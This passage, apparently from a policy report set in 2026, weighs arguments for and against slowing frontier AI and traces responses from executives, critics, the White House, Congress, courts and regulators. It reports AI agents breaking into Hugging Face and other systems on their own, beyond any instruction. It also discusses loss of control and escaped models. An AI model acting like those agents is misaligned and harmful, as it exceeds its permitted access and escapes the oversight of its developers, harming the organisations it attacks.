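Zuckerberg has a different worry about AI, the concentration of power. He thinks it is "literally impossible" to align one benevolent superintelligence with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). In an August essay, he argued for sharing superintelligence "with as many people and businesses as possible" (CBS News, *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*). He also rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He wrote that people who trusted an absolute ruler to provide for them have historically done badly.

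This is a serious objection to a world with one licensed AI developer. It is weaker against Amodei's three steps, which would leave several competing labs in place and put outsiders inside each of them.

In a mid-September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs could pace themselves. He reasoned that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that a lab whose model causes harm faces heavy liability. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. It also used independent evaluators in several areas, and he wrote that "other labs can just do this too." Meta had committed the significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement.

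The Muse delay is a fair point against the claim that no company can hold back alone. But delaying one product by a few months does a company much less harm than falling behind for years, which the signers of the July letter think would happen to a lab that slowed down by itself. The incentives he describes also have gaps. Customers punish only the misalignment they notice, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a disaster that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, or one that would leave no one alive to sue.

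The executives agree on more than the headlines suggest. Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg all want outside evaluators, and even Huang thinks a company should wait when its own system is unsafe. They disagree about whether a common rule is needed. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued more sharply for individual responsibility, saying of the July signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom, but he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, and that the public therefore can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

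### What the companies sell

It is tempting to explain all of this by money. Each executive's position can be compared with the one his company's business would predict.

| Executive | What the company mainly sells | What that would predict | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Opposition to any slowdown; support for open models, whose users need chips too | Both |
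| Zuckerberg, Meta | Advertising | Opposition to rules that protect the labs ahead of Meta | Opposed a common slowdown, but supported outside evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Subscriptions and paid access to closed models | Support for a slowdown that protects its lead; opposition to open rivals | Backed pacing, but OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter |
| Musk, xAI | Subscriptions and paid access to its Grok models | Opposition to a slowdown that would leave xAI behind | Backed pacing |
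| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For its parent, Google: advertising, cloud computing and AI services | Unclear, since a slowdown could protect Google's lead but reduce cloud sales | Backed pacing |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Support for rapid growth in AI use | Urged taking time for safety; Microsoft signed the open-weights letter |

Nvidia's commercial interests best explain Huang's position. Labs that train more slowly may buy fewer chips, and every company that runs an open model on its own machines is a possible customer. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz attributes Huang's support for open models partly to these interests. Still, Huang's refusal to say "hoax" with the president on the call is a little surprising, because agreeing would have been easy.

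Commercial interest is a much weaker explanation for the labs' positions, because it could lead them to either support or oppose a slowdown. A lab that sells better models than its rivals has a reason to keep improving them, but also a reason to support a common rule that preserves its lead. At Dreamforce, according to Huxiu, Amodei said that businesses had realized only 5 to 10% of the value of existing models, so commercial returns did not have to depend on constant improvement. If that is right, a joint slowdown would cost Anthropic less than it appears to, and the company's support for one is weaker evidence that it is willing to make a sacrifice.

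A more precise version of the theory is that companies with the strongest models want to slow down and those behind them don't. This fits Zuckerberg but not Musk, who wants to slow down even though his company doesn't have one of the strongest models. Musk also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause but announced xAI a few months later, so his record doesn't fit a simple commercial or moral explanation.

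OpenAI's signature on the open-weights letter is also hard to explain by commercial interest. The company has released some open-weight models, but it earns its money from closed ones, and free alternatives put pressure on its prices. It may have signed to please developers or the government, but an explanation that needs a new motive for each case that doesn't fit is weak. Zhao and Zuckerberg are even harder to explain this way, because they work for the same company and took different sides on the same day.

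The timing also counts against the theory. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that Altman and Amodei were worrying publicly about runaway AI in the 2010s, whatever one thinks of their business interests now. Altman's blog post on the subject dates from early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Business interests may have helped sustain these beliefs, but they cannot have created beliefs that predate the businesses. Zuckerberg has no comparable record, and Yank-Jacobs accuses him of changing his principles to suit the political climate.

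In Canadian parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said AI executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thought they were mostly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted someone to step in and defuse the race.

### A halt, or nothing to slow down

Krueger thinks the executives are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race. Frontier training requires enormous numbers of chips and data centers with enough energy to run them. If no company anywhere could get those, he argued, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. The practical case for a halt rests mainly on governments' ability to monitor factories, shipments and power stations, which are easier to track than the spread of ideas.

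Lifland wants to stop soon because he doubts that a year or two of research, even sped up by AI, would be enough to make sure superintelligence is aligned.

Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer who helped start the wave of copyright suits against AI companies, thinks a halt is unrealistic. In *Big AI to humanity*, he argues that no technology has ever faced a preemptive global ban like this, and that nuclear treaties came only after decades of competition and did not require complete disarmament. Investors have already bet more than a trillion dollars on AI, and a country that gave it up would become poorer and more vulnerable to its rivals. He adds that the open-weight models already in circulation could do widespread damage in the wrong hands, whether or not research stops.

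The economic argument is the most convincing of these. The argument about existing models is a good reason to prepare for misuse, but people who want a halt mainly fear systems that don't exist yet, and stopping research would affect those. As for precedent, governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had fielded them, although almost nobody stood to make a fortune from those weapons.

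Other commentators think little needs to be stopped. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, makes the most developed case in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written before the July attack. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more worried about lobbyists, politicians and companies that spread whatever fear works best. He draws an analogy to nuclear power, writing that oil companies spent years promoting fear of it, which led to fewer nuclear plants, more air pollution and millions of early deaths. He would restrict harmful uses of AI but not its development.

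The analogy is useful because it shows that caution can kill people too. Amodei would agree, since he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But the analogy's force depends on the size of the danger. Even a very bad nuclear accident leaves survivors who can change the rules, while people worried about superintelligence reject the assumption that society could learn from its mistakes. Ng also believed that his side had already "beat back" the extinction argument, but it was front-page news a few months later.

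Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, dismissed Amodei in September by recalling that in 2019 Amodei had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release openly. That counts against Amodei's judgment, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which have broken into a real company. The investor Michael Burry argued more generally that language models are not artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks), so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. Huang can't make that argument, because a week earlier Axios had listed him among the industry figures invoking AGI's arrival. He rejects a slowdown because he trusts engineers to handle AI's power.

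### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Some critics think extinction is the wrong subject. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode calls the press coverage after Coxon's resignation a misdirection. He thinks the deadlier problem is that America's public interest regulators no longer function. He argues that companies use automation to deny people health care and weaken organized labor, and that reporters covering killer software rarely mention corruption or deregulation. Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, goes further and accuses the companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid discussing harms such as autonomous weapons.

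Bode calls the extinction warnings baseless because no evidence suggests that software is about to gain full human awareness. But the argument about losing control requires a capable system that pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it is aware, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description. Bode also mocks the youth and inexperience of the people giving the warnings. That may be fair to Coxon, who was 27, but it doesn't apply to Pachocki or Christiano. Bode does accept that bad actors could use AI to make bioweapons or take down a power grid, and that the fear of automated hacking is largely genuine.

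Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested his other claim, that the warnings crowd out concern about present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms in any case. A large British study that Ng cites is consistent with this. It found that messages about extinction largely failed to alarm people, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

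This is good evidence that worrying more about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. It only partly answers Bode's complaint, which is about newsrooms and governments, where time is limited, because the experiments measured the opinions of individuals who had read a few headlines. A senator who spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on health insurance. To find out how much that matters, researchers would have to compare what legislatures and newspapers did before and after September.

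Gebru's accusation about motives fits Amodei poorly, because his January essay treated economic upheaval and AI-assisted totalitarianism as separate risks alongside loss of control. The remedies also overlap, since mandatory incident reports and outside inspectors would help people worried about an escaped model and, if a law covered hiring tools, people worried about bias in them.

Butterick's version of the complaint is more useful than Bode's, because he doesn't deny the danger. In 2024 he predicted that an AI catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from a malevolent machine, and he thinks events so far support this. He objects to what he calls the Skynet fallacy, the habit of imagining the danger as science fiction, because it frightens people without leading to realistic policy. Federal laws against computer fraud already cover malicious software, but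 he argues that the government is unwilling to charge AI companies under them, and that new laws are an empty gesture until that changes. He cites a report that the attorney general opposes regulating AI through prosecution.

Huang also thinks existing law is enough. Butterick's point about enforcement applies to the slowdown proposals, because a law that federal officials refuse to enforce would achieve little. This is a real problem for Amodei's plan to let the government block dangerous models. But states and private plaintiffs can go to court too, and Butterick himself represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 copyright cases he counts against AI companies. His criticism of one popular idea, an accident investigator for AI, supports Amodei. He says the National Transportation Safety Board improves aviation safety because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exists to make and enforce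 the rules, and Amodei had proposed modeling AI oversight on the FAA.

### The "missing quadrant"

Most of these commentators assume that AI will transform the world quickly if it is as powerful as its makers believe. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving rapidly, but they think its effects will arrive much more slowly, as people and organizations change. A hospital with an accurate diagnostic model, for instance, still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for a mistake.

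This separates the three researchers from Ng and LeCun as well as from people who want a halt. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that the process ends in superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. A computer can verify a proof or test a program, and developers can use the results to train a model repeatedly. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to check whether a research direction was wise. The researchers would put more effort into reforming institutions and, above all, into societal resilience, the ability of banks, hospitals and software companies to withstand an attack or recover from one. They consider resilience the most neglected defense.

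Their argument about institutions is persuasive for jobs, productivity and most of the benefits of AI. It is less reassuring about harm, since the July agents did not need Hugging Face to adopt them. Recursive self-improvement could also happen largely inside a few labs, which are unusually quick to use their own products. The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks therefore matters more to the dispute than slow adoption in hospitals, because it affects what AI can do inside a lab as well as outside. Human judgment will go on limiting AI research if the gap persists, but the case for a speed limit becomes much stronger if it closes.

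Resilience and pacing are also closer than they might seem. In July, Altman's stated reason for pacing was to give society time to harden itself. People who disagree about superintelligence can still want the same security work done.

### Left and right

Opinions did not divide along the usual political lines. Sanders, on the left, wants to ban superintelligence. Bode and Gebru also attack the AI companies from the left, but they think the extinction warnings are nonsense or a diversion. Trump calls the fear a hoax, but Musk, whom Bode loathes for his right-wing politics, says that Amodei is right. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Butterick noted that the opinion pages of major newspapers were carrying demands for action, and linked to one piece in the New York Times and another in the more conservative Wall Street Journal that argued for a pause. The liberal CNN commentator Van Jones,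 who had been in meetings with large technology companies and Trump officials, said that "nobody's flying the plane on this" and that people should take the departing employees very seriously.

People on both sides of the debate also distrust the companies. The Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, and both safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development backed a Center for AI Safety statement against Anthropic that month.

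People divide less clearly by party than by how likely they think a catastrophe is and whom they trust to prevent one. Someone can fear superintelligence and distrust the government that would regulate it, or think the fear absurd and still want the companies taken to court. Butterick links to an argument by Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that prosecutors do not need new laws to pursue the heads of AI companies. Huang made nearly the same point about new laws at Dreamforce, but he wanted the companies to move faster.

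## How American politicians responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed one. On September 13, in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he accepted that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces", which he did not identify, were bringing up things that would not happen.

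House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, gave CNN a similar answer the same day. He opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted the technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, but several of their leaders had just said they couldn't do enough without the government's help.

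### The White House's reasons

Trump's main argument was the race with China. His slogan implies that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he fears that a company could win the race and then lose control of what it had built. In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that the call for a slowdown came from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which together build most of the models the United States is racing with.

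Trump also thinks that AI is supercharging the economy and that heavy regulation would get in the way, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). This is a real drawback of slowing down, and Amodei accepts that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger, which Trump put at roughly nothing. He had dismissed fears of extinction a few days before Doonbeg, and on September 14 he told Jensen Huang's audience by phone that robots were not going to take over the world. He gave no evidence for this. He wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

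Trump was also suspicious of the companies' motives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks had nearly the opposite suspicion, and accused the labs of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals. Both men could be partly right, since a mild law might protect the leading companies and a harsh one might ruin them. But Trump's version makes it harder to argue that the labs are acting out of greed, because a company trying to make money would not normally ask for rules that would bankrupt it.

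Later that month, Trump told reporters that frontier models are complex and hard for outsiders to get into, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who used them for harm. That could work against a criminal who uses AI to steal money, but it would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, where there was no hacker to arrest because the AI agents broke in without anyone telling them to.

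### What the administration did

Until the summer of 2026, Trump's policies mostly matched this rhetoric. Soon after taking office in January 2025, he revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight, and six months later his government published a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the federal approach in mid-2026 as voluntary and focused on security and AI adoption.

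The most important step in that approach was the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates it to June 1. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. A company could decline to take part and still release its model.

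On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Because no AI safety law gave them the power to act, they used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic could not restore the models until July 1. Garekar writes that the White House proved it has a "kill switch". The government also had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

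The rules of this system are secret. The voluntary framework came out of a meeting at the White House in early August between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller labs. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

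Trump called the fear of AI a hoax while his officials were taking AI models off the market. These positions don't necessarily conflict. The officials were worried about hackers using a powerful tool, and a person can take that seriously while thinking that talk of machines killing everyone is nonsense. The administration's distrust of regulation is harder to reconcile with its actions. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block models that failed independent tests. That same month, the government blocked Anthropic's models without a public test, published criteria or a law written for the purpose.

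This episode also gave Anthropic an ordinary business reason to want a law. A company that has lost its best products for almost three weeks would probably prefer a predictable process with written rules, even strict ones. It could have that self-interested motive without planning to shut out rivals or slow anyone down.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The AI executives Trump had planned to summon came to the White House on September 29, where he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

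The accord uses the term "super intelligence" in its title to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. He also asked Congress to write the new name into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Congress did, anyone proposing to ban superintelligence in the older sense would have to explain that they did not mean a ban on all AI.

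The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls on frontier models. The accord had no dates, but the companies and a White House task force settled on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the full list.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
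| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Team formed by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that someone fixes the problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

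The six also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but committed to following the measures either way.

Some of this is useful. The controls apply during training, so they would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack. The board committee also addresses a weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A director who has seen such a warning can at least ask management how it responded.

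The accord's checks resemble those on a public company's accounts, which include internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the accord has no counterpart to the laws that require those checks, the accounting standards that define what an auditor has to look for, or the regulators who can punish a company that lies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

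The accord also has no provisions on pace, such as a speed limit, a waiting period, or a level of capability at which the companies would stop. An outside auditor might resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, but the companies did not promise to give auditors the same access as employees. Huang, who opposes an industry-wide slowdown, and Amodei, who campaigns for one, could both sign without changing their positions.

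The participants described the accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg, who had argued against a common slowdown, agreed with Amodei that it was only a start and told reporters that the accord was not the only thing they would ever do.

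The December deadlines make the pledges easier to check. By early January, reporters can ask each company to name its auditor. They still won't know how good the audit is, and a company could meet every deadline while training its next model as fast as it can.

### Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by the time of the accord. Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on the technology, and that consensus was "elusive". The first point is a fair warning against detailed rules, and Amodei gave much the same reason for not asking for binding tests in 2023 and 2024. But AI is unlikely to slow down so that lawmakers can catch up, so Congress would never act if it always treated rapid change as a reason to wait. It could instead set general duties and let an agency update the tests.

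In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, or pay fines of at least $1 million a day. The senators proposed this about nine months before Amodei asked for mandatory tests in Anthropic's June 2026 essay.

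Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. Khan notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

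#### Sanders and the superintelligence ban

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, wanted to go much further. That summer he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not. On September 9, the day after Coxon's resignation, he promised a bill to pause development and ban superintelligence. He welcomed the executives' support for a slowdown but called it "not enough", and said that a driver racing toward a cliff has to hit the brakes. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports that he also wanted Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty with the same aims.

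A pause and a ban on superintelligence would need different laws. Lawmakers can define a pause using things that already exist, such as training runs above a certain size. Nobody has built superintelligence, and the usual definition describes what the finished system can do. By then it would be too late for a ban to prevent anything, so a workable law would have to set an earlier limit, for example on computing power or on how much of AI research a model can do by itself. Companies would argue over any such limit, because it would probably stop some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one.

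Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York avoided that problem in a separate bill. It would ban both the building of more AI computing power in the United States and related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. They said this would stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs and build "an AI that destroys the planet".

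This bill would be simpler to enforce, because inspectors can count data centers much more easily than they can measure intelligence, but it is also cruder. It would limit computing power for hospitals and small businesses as well as frontier labs, while the labs could go on training models with the chips they already have. Capabilities would continue to rise if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each chip. Some of the bill's supporters are mainly concerned about jobs, and they might want a broad limit.

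Neither idea came close to becoming law that fall. A week after Sanders promised his bill, Garekar described a ban on superintelligence as one of several loose proposals in Congress, alongside measures against biological and nuclear threats. Congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plan.

#### Republicans who disagreed with the White House

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Hawley's bill would impose the kind of mandatory testing that the president opposed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, led by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The administration had supported the moratorium. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

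These Republicans had various concerns, few of them mainly about extinction. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in her state, and many of her colleagues objected to the federal government overriding the states. Still, 99 votes in a divided Senate suggest that Republicans will sometimes vote against the AI industry's wishes when the issue concerns families or states' rights. A safety bill written around those concerns might do better than one about superintelligence.

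### The conservative case against a pause

Conservatives who opposed a pause had better arguments than the claim that AI risk is a hoax. In an article published before Amodei's September essay, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, accepted that AI carries immense risks and has profound effects on cybersecurity. It argued that neither a treaty nor a limit on computing power would reduce those risks.

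The article compares AI with nuclear weapons. Five recognized states had them when countries ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired them since. North Korea and Pakistan ignored the treaty. America's allies mostly chose not to acquire them because the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering because they trust that promise less. On this view, a country's security depends on American power, and a treaty that nobody can enforce adds little.

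But the same history can support a treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, nine do. American security guarantees deserve much of the credit, as the article argues, but the treaty also gave countries inspections and a shared rule that made cheating riskier. Slowing the spread of dangerous technology would help people who mainly want time. The analogy is less encouraging in another way, because people worried about losing control of AI think a single developer could be enough to destroy the world, which nine nuclear states have so far not done.

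The article also argues that a pause would come too late. Chinese hackers have already used a program built on an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites, and no treaty can take such models back. In this view, a country under constant attack would be foolish to give up advanced tools and hope that somebody else punishes the attackers.

This is a good objection to disarming, but pacing would let defenders keep the tools they have while delaying better ones. The delay would matter less if attackers also had to wait, which a slowdown in the United States alone would not guarantee. The article's argument is therefore much stronger against Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill than against a slowdown that includes China.

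The conservative critics mostly did not explain how to protect the country from a model that its own developer cannot control. If treaties don't work and domestic limits only help rivals, the remaining plan is to stay ahead and fix vulnerabilities quickly, which might protect the country from hackers but not from such a model.

### After the midterms

Garekar reported in September that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act before the elections. Democrats won the midterms in early November, and Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow data center construction. By late November, according to Stanton, Democrats were considering more oversight of the industry.

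The election made hearings and investigations more likely, since a party that controls a chamber can call executives to testify and demand documents. It raised the chances of a new law much less, because Trump can veto any bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate. Democrats also have no shared plan. Sanders wants to stop AI development, whereas Trahan was drafting a framework to regulate it.

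In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer without waiting for Congress. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Duball had noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with AI misuse.

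The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI law, and that power could matter for the accord too. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models, and nobody does, the FTC might be able to treat the statement as deceptive, much as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. A voluntary pledge would then have some legal force, though a company can avoid such a case by promising less.

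The investigation also shows that the administration was willing to use existing law to pressure the labs, despite what Trump said about self-policing. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's account of the incident may help the state, because one of the company's teams had seen some of the agents' messages weeks before the attack. But foreseeing that agents might talk to each other is different from foreseeing that hundreds of them would break into another company.

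OpenAI was already facing a private class action in San Francisco over the same attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it under a California law against computer fraud. They argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the agents acted on their own.

These cases partly answer Butterick's complaint that the federal government is unwilling to use its existing laws against AI companies. A ruling that a developer must pay for what its agents do would give every lab a financial reason to contain them, without action from Congress or the president. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm from AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. Liability alone works best for harms like the July attack, which leave a victim able to sue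 and a company able to pay. A court can't compensate anyone after an extinction, and it usually acts on smaller disasters only after they have happened.

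## The objection that China would not slow down, and responses abroad

The most common objection to a slowdown starts from the fact that American laws and courts cannot reach a lab in Beijing. The argument is that if only American labs slow down, the United States loses its lead and the danger remains, because Chinese developers will build the same systems a little later. Trump made this argument in Doonbeg, and the Washington Free Beacon wrote, "Unilateral disarmament does not work."

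If the United States has a long enough lead in AI, it could slow down alone and China's attitude would hardly matter. With a short lead, it would need China to slow down too, so the objection succeeds if the Chinese government is unwilling to hold back its labs or if no one could verify that it was doing so.

### How long the lead is

Amodei estimated in November that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese labs. Among models that anyone can download, the Americans may not be ahead. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1 as an alternative to Chinese ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). America's advantage is in closed models. On Amazon's own coding test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% of tasks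 and Ergo passed 65%. Public tests may also understate the lead, because OpenAI and its American rivals have stronger models they have not released.

However sharply a country slows down on its own, it can delay its AI progress by no more than the length of its lead before it loses that lead. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than a year. Suppose it is nine months, and American labs cut their pace by half while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after eighteen months, during which the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed American AI by nine months. If the Americans cut their pace by only a quarter, the Chinese labs take three years to catch up, but the delay is still nine months.

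The result changes if Chinese labs also slow down, willingly or not. If a chip shortage cuts their pace by a quarter while American labs cut theirs by half, the Chinese labs need three years to close a nine-month gap, and the delay doubles to eighteen months. Real progress is less smooth. Chinese labs also learn partly by distilling American models, so slower American progress would probably hold them back somewhat.

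US officials have been trying to create such a shortage. Even chips they had licensed for sale to China were still not moving in mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Chinese labs had gotten around the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

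That is only one company's expectation, and fewer releases might not slow progress proportionally, since each could be a bigger step. But it suggests that the lead depends partly on American policy. The assumption that Chinese labs would continue at full speed while American labs slowed down is weaker than it was a year ago.

Open-weight models add another drawback to a slowdown. If American labs held back while Chinese labs kept releasing them, the best models that hackers could download and foreign governments could adopt for free would keep improving. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China was already courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The United States could therefore lose customers and influence before it lost its technical lead.

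### Spending the lead on safety

Supporters of pacing reply that a lead is only valuable if a country can use it, and that the best use is safety. Being first does not protect anyone from the dangers of their own model. A developer with a nine-month lead over its closest rival has time to stop and investigate a warning sign, but one with a one-week lead does not.

Safety research also spreads, which people overlook when they object that the danger would remain. A company that found a reliable way to make AI agents do what people intend could publish it, and Chinese labs would have a commercial reason to copy it, because their customers want such agents too. The danger would then be smaller even if the United States had used up its whole lead.

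Opponents of any unilateral step answer that the lead is also useful for cyberdefense and perhaps for war. A government that gives up its lead to allow time for research will certainly have a stronger rival, but it can't be sure the research will succeed.

This is a serious drawback, but its size depends on how much of its lead a country gives up. The Trump administration itself took Anthropic's two best models off the market for almost three weeks in June, and the United States kept its lead. David Sacks, who is hostile to a coordinated slowdown, did not object to a company slowing down by itself because its unreleased models were too frightening. "I support your decision to be responsible," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Garekar. That view is hard to reconcile with the belief that every unilateral delay hands the race to China. The objection is very strong against a pause of several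 years by the United States alone, but weak against a few weeks of testing before a release.

### What Chinese authorities have said

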